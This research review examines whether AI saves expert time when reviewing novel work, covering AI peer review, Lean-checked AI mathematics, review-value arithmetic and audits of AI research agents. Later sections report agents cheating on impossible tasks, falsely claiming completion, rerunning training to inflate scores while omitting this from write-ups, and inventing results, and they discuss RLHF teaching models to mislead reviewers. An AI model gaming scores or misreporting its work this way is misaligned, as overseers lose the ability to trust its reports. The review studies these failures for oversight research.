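Human reviewers also comment on novelty more often. Nguyen and colleagues compared AI and human comments on 70 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences. People wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, a group that included comments on novelty. However, the AI systems attach each comment to a particular passage, and the researchers excluded the overall assessments that the systems also write. This may explain much of the difference.

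Asking an AI system directly whether a paper is original is a fairer test, but researchers have only recently begun to do this. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) describes its experiment as the first to compare AI assessments of novelty with those written by human reviewers.

AI reviewers differ in how often they call a paper's contribution novel. *PRISM* (2026) found that when the AI system SEA commented on novelty, it called the contribution novel 83% of the time, compared with 62% for human reviewers and 41% for another system, DeepReview.

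*PRISM* also checked these claims against earlier papers and found that claims of novelty were better supported than doubts about it, from both people and AI systems. Doubts are harder to support because they require finding the earlier paper, while a claim of novelty counts as supported if the search finds nothing similar. In a niche field where much of the work is hard to find online, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of novelty, so an AI reviewer relying on it would be especially likely to mistake old ideas for new ones.

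Human opinions of novelty are a doubtful measure, since reviewers have often failed to see the importance of a new idea. In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) instead compared reviewers' scores with several measures of what happened to a paper later. One was disruption, which is high when later researchers cite a paper without also citing the work it built on. Both human reviewers and the nine AI models tested tended to give disruptive papers lower scores.

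If this result holds more widely, AI reviewers share a human bias against field-changing work, and training them to agree with human reviewers would preserve it. But the models tested are well behind current ones and were poor reviewers in other ways. Their average scores were between about 7.5 and 9 out of 10, while people typically gave the same papers between 3 and 7. They were fairly accurate on papers that people rated highly, but overrated the worst papers by about five points. Because they gave nearly every paper a high score, they can't be much use for finding the few very good ones.

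Another weakness of tests on old papers is that a model's training data may include information about how the papers were received. Nguyen and colleagues paired highly regarded papers with poorly regarded ones, and the best system made more criticisms of the poorly regarded one in 83% of pairs. The papers dated from 2021 and 2022, so the training data could have included discussion of the famous ones. Reviewers have to judge a paper when it is new and has no reputation yet.

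No study has yet sorted papers by novelty and compared how much AI helps reviewers with each group. There is also very little evidence on how AI affects reviewing time. *OpenNovelty* (2026) presents a system that writes reports on a paper's novelty, but leaves testing whether the reports make reviewers more efficient to future work.

The best available figures on time saved come from a survey that Kim, Deng and colleagues ran after ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference. Of the reviewers who had used AI, 76% said it reduced the time they spent and 13% said it increased it. These are the reviewers' own estimates, and they don't distinguish novel papers from routine ones. The most common uses were polishing the reviewer's own text (74%) and understanding the paper (67%), so much of the saving may have come from writing and reading rather than judging the research.

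## Did AI help experts check unprecedented mathematics?

The mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 is the clearest case so far of expert review without precedents. Much of it solved previously unsolved problems, so reviewers had no earlier solutions to compare it with. Computer checking spared experts from verifying many of the proofs step by step, which is normally the slowest part of review. They still had to decide whether the computer had checked the right theorem, and AI has given them useful but imperfect help with that. There is almost no data on how many expert hours either kind of help saved.

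### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Checking the manuscripts by hand would take far longer, about 28 years for one expert spending two weeks on each.

Around 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, which checks formal proofs, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors, according to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026).

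OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two depended on. The quick withdrawal shows that someone could find the error in a day, but not whether AI helped.

None of the three had Lean code. This fits the idea that errors survive where Lean hasn't checked, but it is weak evidence. There was only one underlying mistake, and 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so a mistake in a random manuscript would probably have been in one without code.

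OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer assumptions. By 9 October the company had withdrawn or changed 17 manuscripts, 2.4% of the total. The true share with problems could be much higher, since experts could not have read most of them in three days.

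### What a formal proof settles

A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof. The statement is code that defines exactly what the theorem claims. The proof is a series of steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the definitions, the rules of logic and earlier results. If the code compiles without gaps or extra assumptions, a reviewer doesn't need to read the proof to know that the statement is true as written.

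The length of the proof then hardly affects how much time the reviewer needs. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of code. His own computer ran out of memory, but he could compile the code once Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Lean itself can have soundness bugs, which could let it accept a false theorem. Its developers published an account of one in August 2026. Checking a proof with a second, independently written kernel reduces this risk.

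A more common problem is a statement that does not mean what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the proof may still compile. *EconCSLib* (2026), which describes a project to formalise research in economics and computation, reports that mismatches between the written and formal statements are the most common problem it has found. In some cases, the code assumed something that it should have proved.

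Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that had Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it did.

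### A gap in the matrix-multiplication proof

A later OpenAI preprint has a subtler gap between its theorem and its Lean proof. The school method of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ multiplications, and faster methods lower the exponent. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, that the preprint, posted on 24 November, gives the best possible exponent as exactly 9/4. The theorem covers methods that use division, but the Lean proof covers only methods that don't.

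The gap affects only the claim that nothing does better than 9/4, because proving that means ruling out methods with division too. A method without division is enough to show that 9/4 is achievable. Volker Strassen proved in 1973 that division gives almost no advantage in calculations of this kind, so a standard argument may fill the gap. However, compiling the code neither reveals the gap nor fills it, so a reviewer has to notice it, know Strassen's result and check that it applies.

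### How much of the code people have to read

Reading a formal statement is quick when its terms are already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, whose definitions human experts have checked carefully. It can be slow when the statement needs terms that Mathlib lacks, as with the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, whose formal statement currently needs over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

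The company Axiom Math has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file that states the theorem depends on over 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right.

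This makes sense for a classification. If the code defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the claim that the list is complete would be false and impossible to prove. Proving that something exists doesn't check the definitions in this way, because loose definitions usually make the proof easier.

How much experts must check therefore depends on what is new. A new proof of a theorem stated in familiar terms may need little human checking, however strange its reasoning is. A theorem that depends on newly formalised definitions needs much more, and few people may know both the subject and Lean well enough to do it.

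### The Yang–Mills committee

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. A Millennium Prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions, and that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI's model proved the first part, and the company took the proof, unsolicited, to five outside experts.

The committee, chaired by the physicist David Gross, had a Lean proof and a written one. The written proof was 1,147 pages long, according to Lausson (2026) in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*. On 3 November the committee said it was checking that the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones, and that the Lean proof agreed with the written one.

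On 25 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in a further statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's original formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

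As a simpler example, physicists have long known how to construct theories of particles that never interact, and those theories satisfy the standard axioms for quantum field theory. Proving only that some theory satisfies the axioms would therefore give a true and checkable theorem, but not a new one. Only someone who understands the subject can see which extra conditions would rule out these non-interacting theories.

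The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction depends on. Lean can't help with this, because a formal proof is equally valid whoever had the idea. An AI search of the literature might find the earlier work, but a specialist still has to judge how much the new proof draws on it.

Neither statement gives the committee's working hours or mentions any use of AI in its review, so the case shows what was left for experts to do but not how many hours they saved. The committee has also not kept up with all the material. On 25 November it released the remaining OpenAI proofs in its possession, marked as unassessed, and said it would recruit more experts.

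### AI help with checking statements

Lean code that compiles is becoming easier to produce, but *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a second bottleneck, which is checking whether the code contains the intended mathematics. Researchers have started to build review assistants to help with this check.

Some tools reduce how much a person has to read. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) cites a project on Brownian motion, a kind of random movement, in which the main theorem and everything it depends on make up 227 linked items of code. A tool picked out 14 whose meaning a person should check.

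The *EconCSLib* project makes the comparison easier by showing reviewers the paper's statement beside the Lean statement, along with an AI translation of the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematical notation. The AI doesn't see the paper while translating, so it can't copy the paper's statement. If the translation differs from that statement, the reviewer has a specific discrepancy to investigate.

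*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that links each assumption in a Lean theorem to the matching phrase in the paper. An author can confirm the links one by one without reading the Lean proof. In one of the developers' own papers, the system proved 20 of 29 results and showed that two minor ones were false and could not be repaired. This approach relies on authors knowing what they meant. If an AI system wrote the paper, a reviewer has to work out the intended claim from the text and the field's conventions.

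AI translation into Lean is highly accurate, but not accurate enough to skip the human check. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), all the AI-generated code compiled, and experts judged 473 of 494 formalised items (96%) faithful to the source papers. But a theorem may depend on many items. If it depended on ten, and errors were spread at random, the chance that all ten were faithful would be 65%.

In *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026), Martin Vechev, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, says his group found inconsistencies in AI mathematics from OpenAI, Axiom Math and 29 other projects. In several cases, the paper described one method and the code used another. His group built a system called HumanLean to prevent this, and human reviewers found no mismatches in the nine papers it formalised. This is a small test, because a system that produced a mismatch in one paper in ten would still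 have a 39% chance of passing it.

Leonardo de Moura, who co-founded the organisation that develops Lean, doubts that another AI tool is the solution. He thinks errors in stating a problem are serious, but he is less worried when a paper's argument differs from the one in its code, because Lean has verified the theorem either way. A reader who only needs the theorem can ignore the written argument, but one who wants to reuse the method could waste months on an argument that nobody has checked.

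Some of the ground-truth labels for testing these tools may be wrong. *LeanReviewBench* contains 87 cases where the code matches the intended mathematics and 110 where it doesn't. GPT-6 Astra first labelled the cases, and a person decided those where its confidence was low, so any errors it made with high confidence may remain.

These results show that AI can find and present the parts of a formal proof that need human judgment. None comes from a comparison of experts with and without the tools, so they don't show how much faster or more accurate the tools make experts.

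### Finding errors in ordinary papers

Most mathematics has no formal proof, but AI can still help people check it by looking for counterexamples. If a paper claims that every odd number above 1 is prime, 9 is a counterexample, and a reader can confirm this without trusting whoever suggested it.

Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a large test of this approach in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers on the preprint site arXiv and search for counterexamples. They then had each counterexample verified and classified by severity.

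| Most serious problem found | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Clear intention, but the literal wording fails | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The share of papers with major errors fell by three quarters, although the later figure represents only two papers. Gehrunger thinks some authors had probably begun checking their drafts with AI and fixing what it found. But he notes that a model may find it harder to spot errors in AI-written arguments, and by then over a quarter of papers on the site acknowledged AI use.

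The falling error rate could mean that authors are correcting their drafts and AI review is working. It could also mean that models overlook errors in AI-written mathematics, so review is getting weaker as more papers need it. To find out, researchers could plant the same kinds of error in human-written and AI-written proofs and compare how many the models catch.

Alonso Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, ran a smaller test on a few dozen published papers in areas that interested him. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) reports that AI flagged a mistake in five of them and that he confirmed all five. In one of his own papers, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found a fault in the proof of a theorem about symmetry, and added that the theorem still seemed to hold. His co-author had pointed out the same fault a few months earlier.

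Castillo-Ramirez says that confirming a specific objection can take a few minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. But the faster task can't replace the slower one. Confirming a counterexample shows that the paper has a mistake, but an expert who receives no objections still doesn't know whether the paper is correct. Castillo-Ramirez acknowledges that he can't tell how many mistakes the AI missed.

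He suggests that journals run an AI check on each submission and have referees examine any concrete objections. This would use experts' time well when the objections are right or easy to dismiss. Referees would still have to do the rest of the work unless the journal accepted a lower standard for papers that received no objections.

The success of counterexamples fits the finding that reviewers in the DeepMind experiment benefited from evidence without a verdict. Counterexamples are especially good evidence because a person who can follow the claim can usually test them directly. They work even on a new theorem in an obscure field, as long as the theorem is false and an example can show it. A true theorem has no counterexample, so this kind of search would miss an unjustified step in its proof.

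### Proofs that nobody has read

Formal checking also faces an older objection. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which they read the proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it and use it in their own work. The three cited an estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, most of which their colleagues ignored. They argued that long formal proofs that computer programs work correctly would attract no readers and so could not earn the same trust.

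Lean is a good way to check whether a theorem is true. A single program, the kernel, checks every proof, so expert scrutiny of the kernel makes all of them more trustworthy. People need to read only the statement and its definitions, not the millions of lines that follow. Boredom with tedious proofs was a large part of the original problem, and a computer doesn't get bored.

The reply doesn't help much with understanding, as the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis shows. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a family of functions that control how prime numbers are distributed. The mathematician Levent Alpöge's proof exists only in Lean. *ProofVMM* (2026), a paper on auditing Lean proofs, lists an independent re-check of the Riemann hypothesis code, which covered 175,187 modules and included an audit of the statement.

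Even so, mathematicians have organised a large project to work on the proof, called the GRH Polymath. Torres reports that Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed this open online collaboration on 24 November. It aims to check and simplify the proof, study any new mathematics in it, write a version that people can read and sort out the related literature.

The first aim is partly to establish whether the theorem is true and partly to understand why it is true and what else might follow. Referees and readers normally explore those last two questions while checking a proof. With formal checking, experts can leave those questions until later without leaving the theorem in doubt, but someone still has to explore them if mathematicians are to learn from the result.

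Marco Trombetti, a professor at the University of Naples, uses "humanization" to describe work such as turning fifty pages of AI argument into five clear ones. He argues in *ProofForum* that this is a real intellectual contribution, and he worries about how students will learn from enormous formal proofs (Trombetti, 2026). Counting humanization as review makes the savings from Lean look much smaller, but an organisation that only needs to know whether a theorem is true can reasonably leave it out.

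### Novelty or the lack of a check?

In this mathematics, the lack of an independent check is a better predictor than novelty of where AI help fails. Lean, a computer proof checker, can reliably verify the steps of a formal proof even when they are entirely new. Reviewers have found problems in the parts that Lean doesn't check, such as the choice of statement and the credit to earlier work. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because reviewers look hardest at those parts, knowing that Lean has checked the rest.

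Some further support comes from theoretical physics. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test made from research problems that physicists had solved but never published. Each problem would take a leading expert about a day. In September, leading models solved about 60% of the problems, and soon afterwards GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90%.

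When the organisers gave Astra the human solutions to the problems it had apparently failed, it flagged some of those solutions as wrong. The experts checked and confirmed the errors, which raised Astra's score to 49 out of 50, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026). So AI corrected specialists on work that had never appeared online. But the problems all had definite answers that people could recalculate, and 虎嗅网 contrasts them with quantum gravity, where AI can produce consistent theories that no available experiment can test.

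Novelty still matters because new definitions take experts longer to check, and AI-written arguments may contain mistakes that AI reviewers are bad at spotting. Developers can also train models on problems that have a reliable automatic check. Without such a check, an organisation may have both a weaker assistant and no easy way to catch its errors.

The more of a judgment people can state exactly, the better this lesson applies. It should apply fairly well to software with a precise specification and to calculations that a second program can repeat. It applies much less to an experiment or a safety assessment, where the main dispute may be whether the researchers have interpreted the measurements correctly. Even for Yang–Mills theory, which physicists have studied for decades, five experts had to strengthen the formal statement before they could rely on the computer's answer.

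## Are novel outputs the ones that most need expert review?

When an organisation is short of reviewers, it is not clear that expert time does the most good on novel outputs. They are an obvious choice to review first because they seem likely to go wrong and often have no automatic check like the one Lean provides for formal proofs. There is also some evidence that AI systems fail more often on unfamiliar work. However, experts may miss the worst errors in novel outputs, and checks that take less effort can catch many of the others.

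### The value of an hour of review

A simple formula separates these considerations:

value per hour = chance of error × cost of error × added chance of catching it / hours spent

The added chance is how much the review raises the organisation's chance of catching an error. Costs can be in any unit, such as thousands of dollars. Here are two made-up outputs.

| | Novel output | Routine output |
|---|---|---|
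| Chance of error | 20% | 5% |
| Cost of error | 50 | 10 |
| Added chance of catching it | 30 points | 60 points |
| Hours spent | 4 | 0.25 |
| Value per hour | 0.75 | 1.2 |

The expected loss from the novel output is 20 times as large. An hour spent reviewing routine outputs still prevents more harm, because the reviewer can check four of them in that time and is better at spotting their errors.

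The result depends heavily on the cost of an error. If a mistake in the novel output cost 200, reviewing it would be worth 3 per hour. The break-even cost is 80, and an organisation may have little idea whether an unprecedented mistake would cost more or less than 80.

AI help with routine work can change the ranking in either direction. An assistant that cut the routine review to six minutes without reducing its quality would raise the review's value to 3 per hour. But if an AI judge removed four fifths of the routine errors before a person saw them, the value of the quarter-hour review would fall to 0.24 per hour. The premise that novel outputs most need expert review is therefore more plausible for organisations that already have a reliable automatic check on their routine outputs.

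Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, use a similar formula but replace the chance of catching the error with a score for how easily a reviewer could correct it. They tested it on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 144. Ranking answers by risk alone and by review value selected almost the same number of wrong answers. But about 102 of those selected by value could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 43 of those selected by risk.

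The value ranking also left every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence unreviewed, because Park and colleagues had assumed such errors were hard to correct. No people took part in the test, so it shows what follows from these assumptions rather than how reviewers perform. The test also gave no credit for stopping a wrong answer that nobody could fix, which may be the most useful thing a reviewer can do with novel research.

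### When nobody can easily check the answer

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan to have AI agents do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents' findings would feed into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. If the estimate is too optimistic, a company might deploy a dangerous model, which could be catastrophic.

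Bowkis and colleagues give two main reasons why such an assessment is hard to supervise. One is that researchers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about what the powerful model would do in that position.

Pieces of evidence can also share a flaw. Suppose ten papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is 10%. A reviewer could check each paper carefully and still overestimate their combined support for a conclusion by treating their errors as independent.

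Most sciences can tolerate some bad judgments because later work corrects them. This happens fairly reliably in physics, where many hypotheses are easy to test, and less reliably in psychology. In alignment research, a company might discover its mistake only after deploying the model.

Bowkis and colleagues also argue that training makes errors harder to catch. If training rewards outputs that people approve of, it discourages the errors they notice but not the ones they miss. Suppose a model makes 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. They miss 24. If training then removes 72 of the obvious errors, reviewers miss only about 17, although the share they catch falls from 76% to 40%. So removing obvious errors does not by itself let more errors through. More would get through only if training also created new subtle errors, or if cleaner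 outputs made reviewers less careful.

There is experimental evidence that training can create such errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared models trained with an imperfect reward with models rewarded for correctness. The imperfect reward led to a much larger increase in how often people accepted wrong outputs. The tasks were question answering and programming, and the models are old, so the size of the effect may differ for current research agents.

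Much of the rest of the argument is conceptual.

| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| AI agents misreport their work on hard tasks | Measured |
| Training on flawed human approval produces errors that people miss | Measured on simpler tasks, argued for research |
| AI agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for | Argued, with examples |
| AI-written studies share more errors than human ones | Argued |
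| Reviewers will miss more errors as the volume of research grows | Argued |
| A badly wrong safety assessment could survive extensive human review | Argued |

For the first step, Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing 29% of the time. Those figures don't measure how often such behaviour would fool reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

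If the argument is right, an error would do enormous harm, but an ordinary expert review adds little chance of catching it, so more hours of the same kind of review may achieve little. Bowkis and colleagues therefore focus on training agents to do these tasks reliably. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that are easier to check and rely on the skill carrying over, or split a hard judgment into parts that people can check.

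Both approaches have unsolved problems. Developers can't confirm that a skill has carried over unless they can check the real task. The smaller parts may still require difficult judgments, and existing methods don't cover how to recombine estimates that share errors. Among other experiments, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a set of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them.

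### What reviewers found in AI-written research

Recent tests of AI research agents give a better idea of how often their work fails and how hard the failures are to spot. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment at the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

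GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a good score by luck. Fable 5 described its repeats as being "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also presented the methods as newer than they were.

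A reviewer who read only the write-ups would have had little chance of noticing the repeated runs. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all such research carefully, which reduces the benefit of having AI do it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

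The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. But they dropped promising ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, then presented the failures as general findings. One reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Epoch AI's result may have differed because its agents had a score to beat, which they could inflate.

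The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. There were also only two papers. But the agents' own reviewing tool reached much the same verdict. It never recommended acceptance in any of about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the experts' criticisms, though it gave serious and minor ones similar prominence. A separate AI tool did recommend accepting early drafts.

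An expert's verdict therefore added little to the stricter AI reviewers' verdicts, even though the work was new and badly flawed. Kirgis and colleagues caution that those reviewers might also have rejected a good paper. Finding out why the agents failed took much longer than rejecting their papers. The researchers spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' records, according to their summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

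Experts can also do part of the review in advance. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers and set the conditions each study had to meet. Nine AI agents attempted all 15, and an AI judge graded the resulting 135 papers against those conditions. No paper met all of its conditions. The judge failed 114 on integrity, most often because a paper claimed work the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

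The scientists set the conditions once for each problem, and the judge then applied them to nine papers. This works for errors that can be described beforehand, such as a number that doesn't match the records. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the agent that passed most often on integrity (11 of 15 times), so it may have been somewhat biased towards its own work.

AI systems are also getting much better at finding errors of known types. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested them on studies of government policies, each with one error from a fixed list of types. The best detection rate rose from around 30% to 99% in eighteen months. This result weakens the case for having experts check every new paper from scratch, but we can infer much less from it about types of error that nobody has thought to list.

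### Human checkpoints in social science

None of those studies compared novel work with routine work. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) come closer in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, where they had AI write social-science studies from familiar and unfamiliar data. They ran 280 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and three experts judged the results without knowing which setup had produced them.

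In half of the 200 main trials, the AI handled every stage, from choosing a question to writing the paper. In the other half, standard code processed the data and calculated the results, and a person had to approve the question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the final paper. Critical failures fell from 72% in the first group to 16% in the second. The researchers used the number of search results in PubMed, a medical literature database, as a rough measure of how familiar each dataset was.

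| Dataset | PubMed results | Failures, AI alone | Failures, with standard code and checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 18,601 | 64% | 12% |
| China Health and Nutrition Survey | 15,772 | 72% | 16% |
| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study | 5,175 | 64% | 20% |
| Qing-dynasty population registers | 2 | 88% | 16% |

The AI working alone failed most often on the Qing-dynasty registers, and the safeguards reduced failures most there, which fits the premise. But each percentage comes from only 25 trials, and the other three datasets showed no steady trend. The registers are also specialised rather than strictly novel, since the studies were of a familiar kind.

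The table also combines the effect of human checkpoints with the effect of standard code. Zhu and colleagues separated the two in the remaining 80 trials. Adding human checkpoints reduced failures from 35% to 20% with standard code and from 70% to 45% without it. These are differences of three and five failures in groups of 20, so they are imprecise. The 80 trials used only the two modern Chinese surveys, so they can't show whether human judgment helped more on the unfamiliar registers.

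In one trial, the AI proposed comparing rural and urban residents to estimate how a Chinese rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation. The two groups were already following different trends before the scheme began, which undermined the comparison. Early drafts understated the problem, but the person at the final checkpoint refused to approve the paper.

Zhu and colleagues counted refusals like this as successes. That makes sense if the aim is to keep bad research from being published, but by that measure a person who refused everything would never have failed. In the main trials with checkpoints, 35% of runs failed the experts' test for credible claims about cause and effect, yet only 16% counted as failures, presumably because people had stopped many of the rest. The researchers didn't measure how long people spent at the checkpoints, so we don't know how much each hour of review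 helped.

### The case for reviewing routine work

The value formula treats each error as separate, which can greatly understate the benefit of routine review. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) points out that AI errors, unlike many human slips, are correlated across cases. A single fault can therefore do a lot of damage when an organisation uses the same system thousands of times.

Suppose an AI system misreads one supplier's date format and gets 200 of 10,000 invoices wrong, at a cost of 10 each. A person checks 150 random invoices, spending 15 minutes on each. They have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake, and if they recognise it, the company can correct all 200. The review is then worth about 50 per hour, far more than either review in the first example. Once the company has fixed the fault, checking more of the same invoices is worth very little.

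This is a good reason to spend some expert time on a random sample of routine outputs, and *When Should Humans Step In?* recommends full human reviews of a random share of cases. It is less of a reason to neglect novel outputs, because their errors can spread too. For example, if an AI agent invents a flawed measure of safety, every later study that uses the measure will have the same flaw.

Experts may also be poor judges of work without close precedents. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which the AI conference NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun. Most of those papers were probably much more conventional than a new kind of safety assessment.

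Experts who disagree about which papers to accept may still be able to find errors, since acceptance also depends on how interesting and important a paper is. But where experts can't tell good work from bad, their review adds no chance of catching an error, so it has no value, however harmful the error would be. An organisation would then do better to limit the damage an error could cause, for instance by trying a new method on a small scale first.

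### Auditing what people understand

Expert review also becomes less useful if the people responsible for AI-written work no longer understand it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any single output is too difficult for an expert. They propose that AI companies let independent auditors test how well staff understand a sample of the research and code they have approved.

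The auditors would choose an important piece of work and question the people responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. Those people could use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer questions. At least one of them would have to explain each important aspect, such as how the software works and why the team chose a particular experiment. If they failed, the company would pause any release that depended on the work until they had fixed the problem. Repeated failures would bring heavier penalties.

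Auditors could choose work because it is novel or important, and they would also choose some at random. If a share f of the company's work would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If only 5% would fail, the same 17 audits have a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. Random audits are therefore good at revealing a widespread loss of understanding but could easily miss one badly understood project.

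The audits would use a lot of expert time, because the auditors need to know the subject and study each piece of work beforehand. The proposal is also untested, but Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people checked automated advice more carefully when they felt accountable for their decisions. The prospect of an audit might therefore improve even the reviews that are never audited.

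An audit of this kind could catch a team that approved an AI agent's study without knowing about its repeated training runs. It would be less effective against mistakes that the whole field shares. For example, a nineteenth-century physicist could have given an excellent explanation of an experiment on the aether, even though the aether does not exist.

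## Do average time savings overstate what experts save on novel work?

Average time savings overstate what experts save on novel work if AI speeds up novel judgments less than routine ones. We can't tell from published averages whether it does, because most of them come from people writing code or helping customers rather than reviewing. None of the studies described here timed expert reviews of novel and routine outputs separately. But simple arithmetic shows how large the overstatement could be, and that averages can also understate the savings on novel work.

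### Averaging speedups

Suppose a team makes 100 judgments a month, and a new review assistant makes the routine ones 5 times as fast and the novel ones 1.1 times as fast.

| | Routine | Novel | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Hours per judgment without AI | 0.5 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Total hours without AI | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Speedup | 5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Total hours with AI | 8 | 73 | 81 |

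The average speedup per judgment is (80 × 5 + 20 × 1.1) / 100, or 4.2, but the team's total time falls only from 120 hours to 81, a speedup of 1.5. A manager who saw only the average might expect the work to take about 28 hours. Novel judgments used to take 67% of the team's time and now take 90%.

Averaging percentages causes the same problem. The assistant saves 80% of the time on each routine judgment and 9% on each novel one, which averages 66% per judgment, but the team's total time falls by only 33%. Averaging the hours saved avoids this problem, because the average of 0.39 hours per judgment, multiplied by 100 judgments, gives the correct total of 39 hours.

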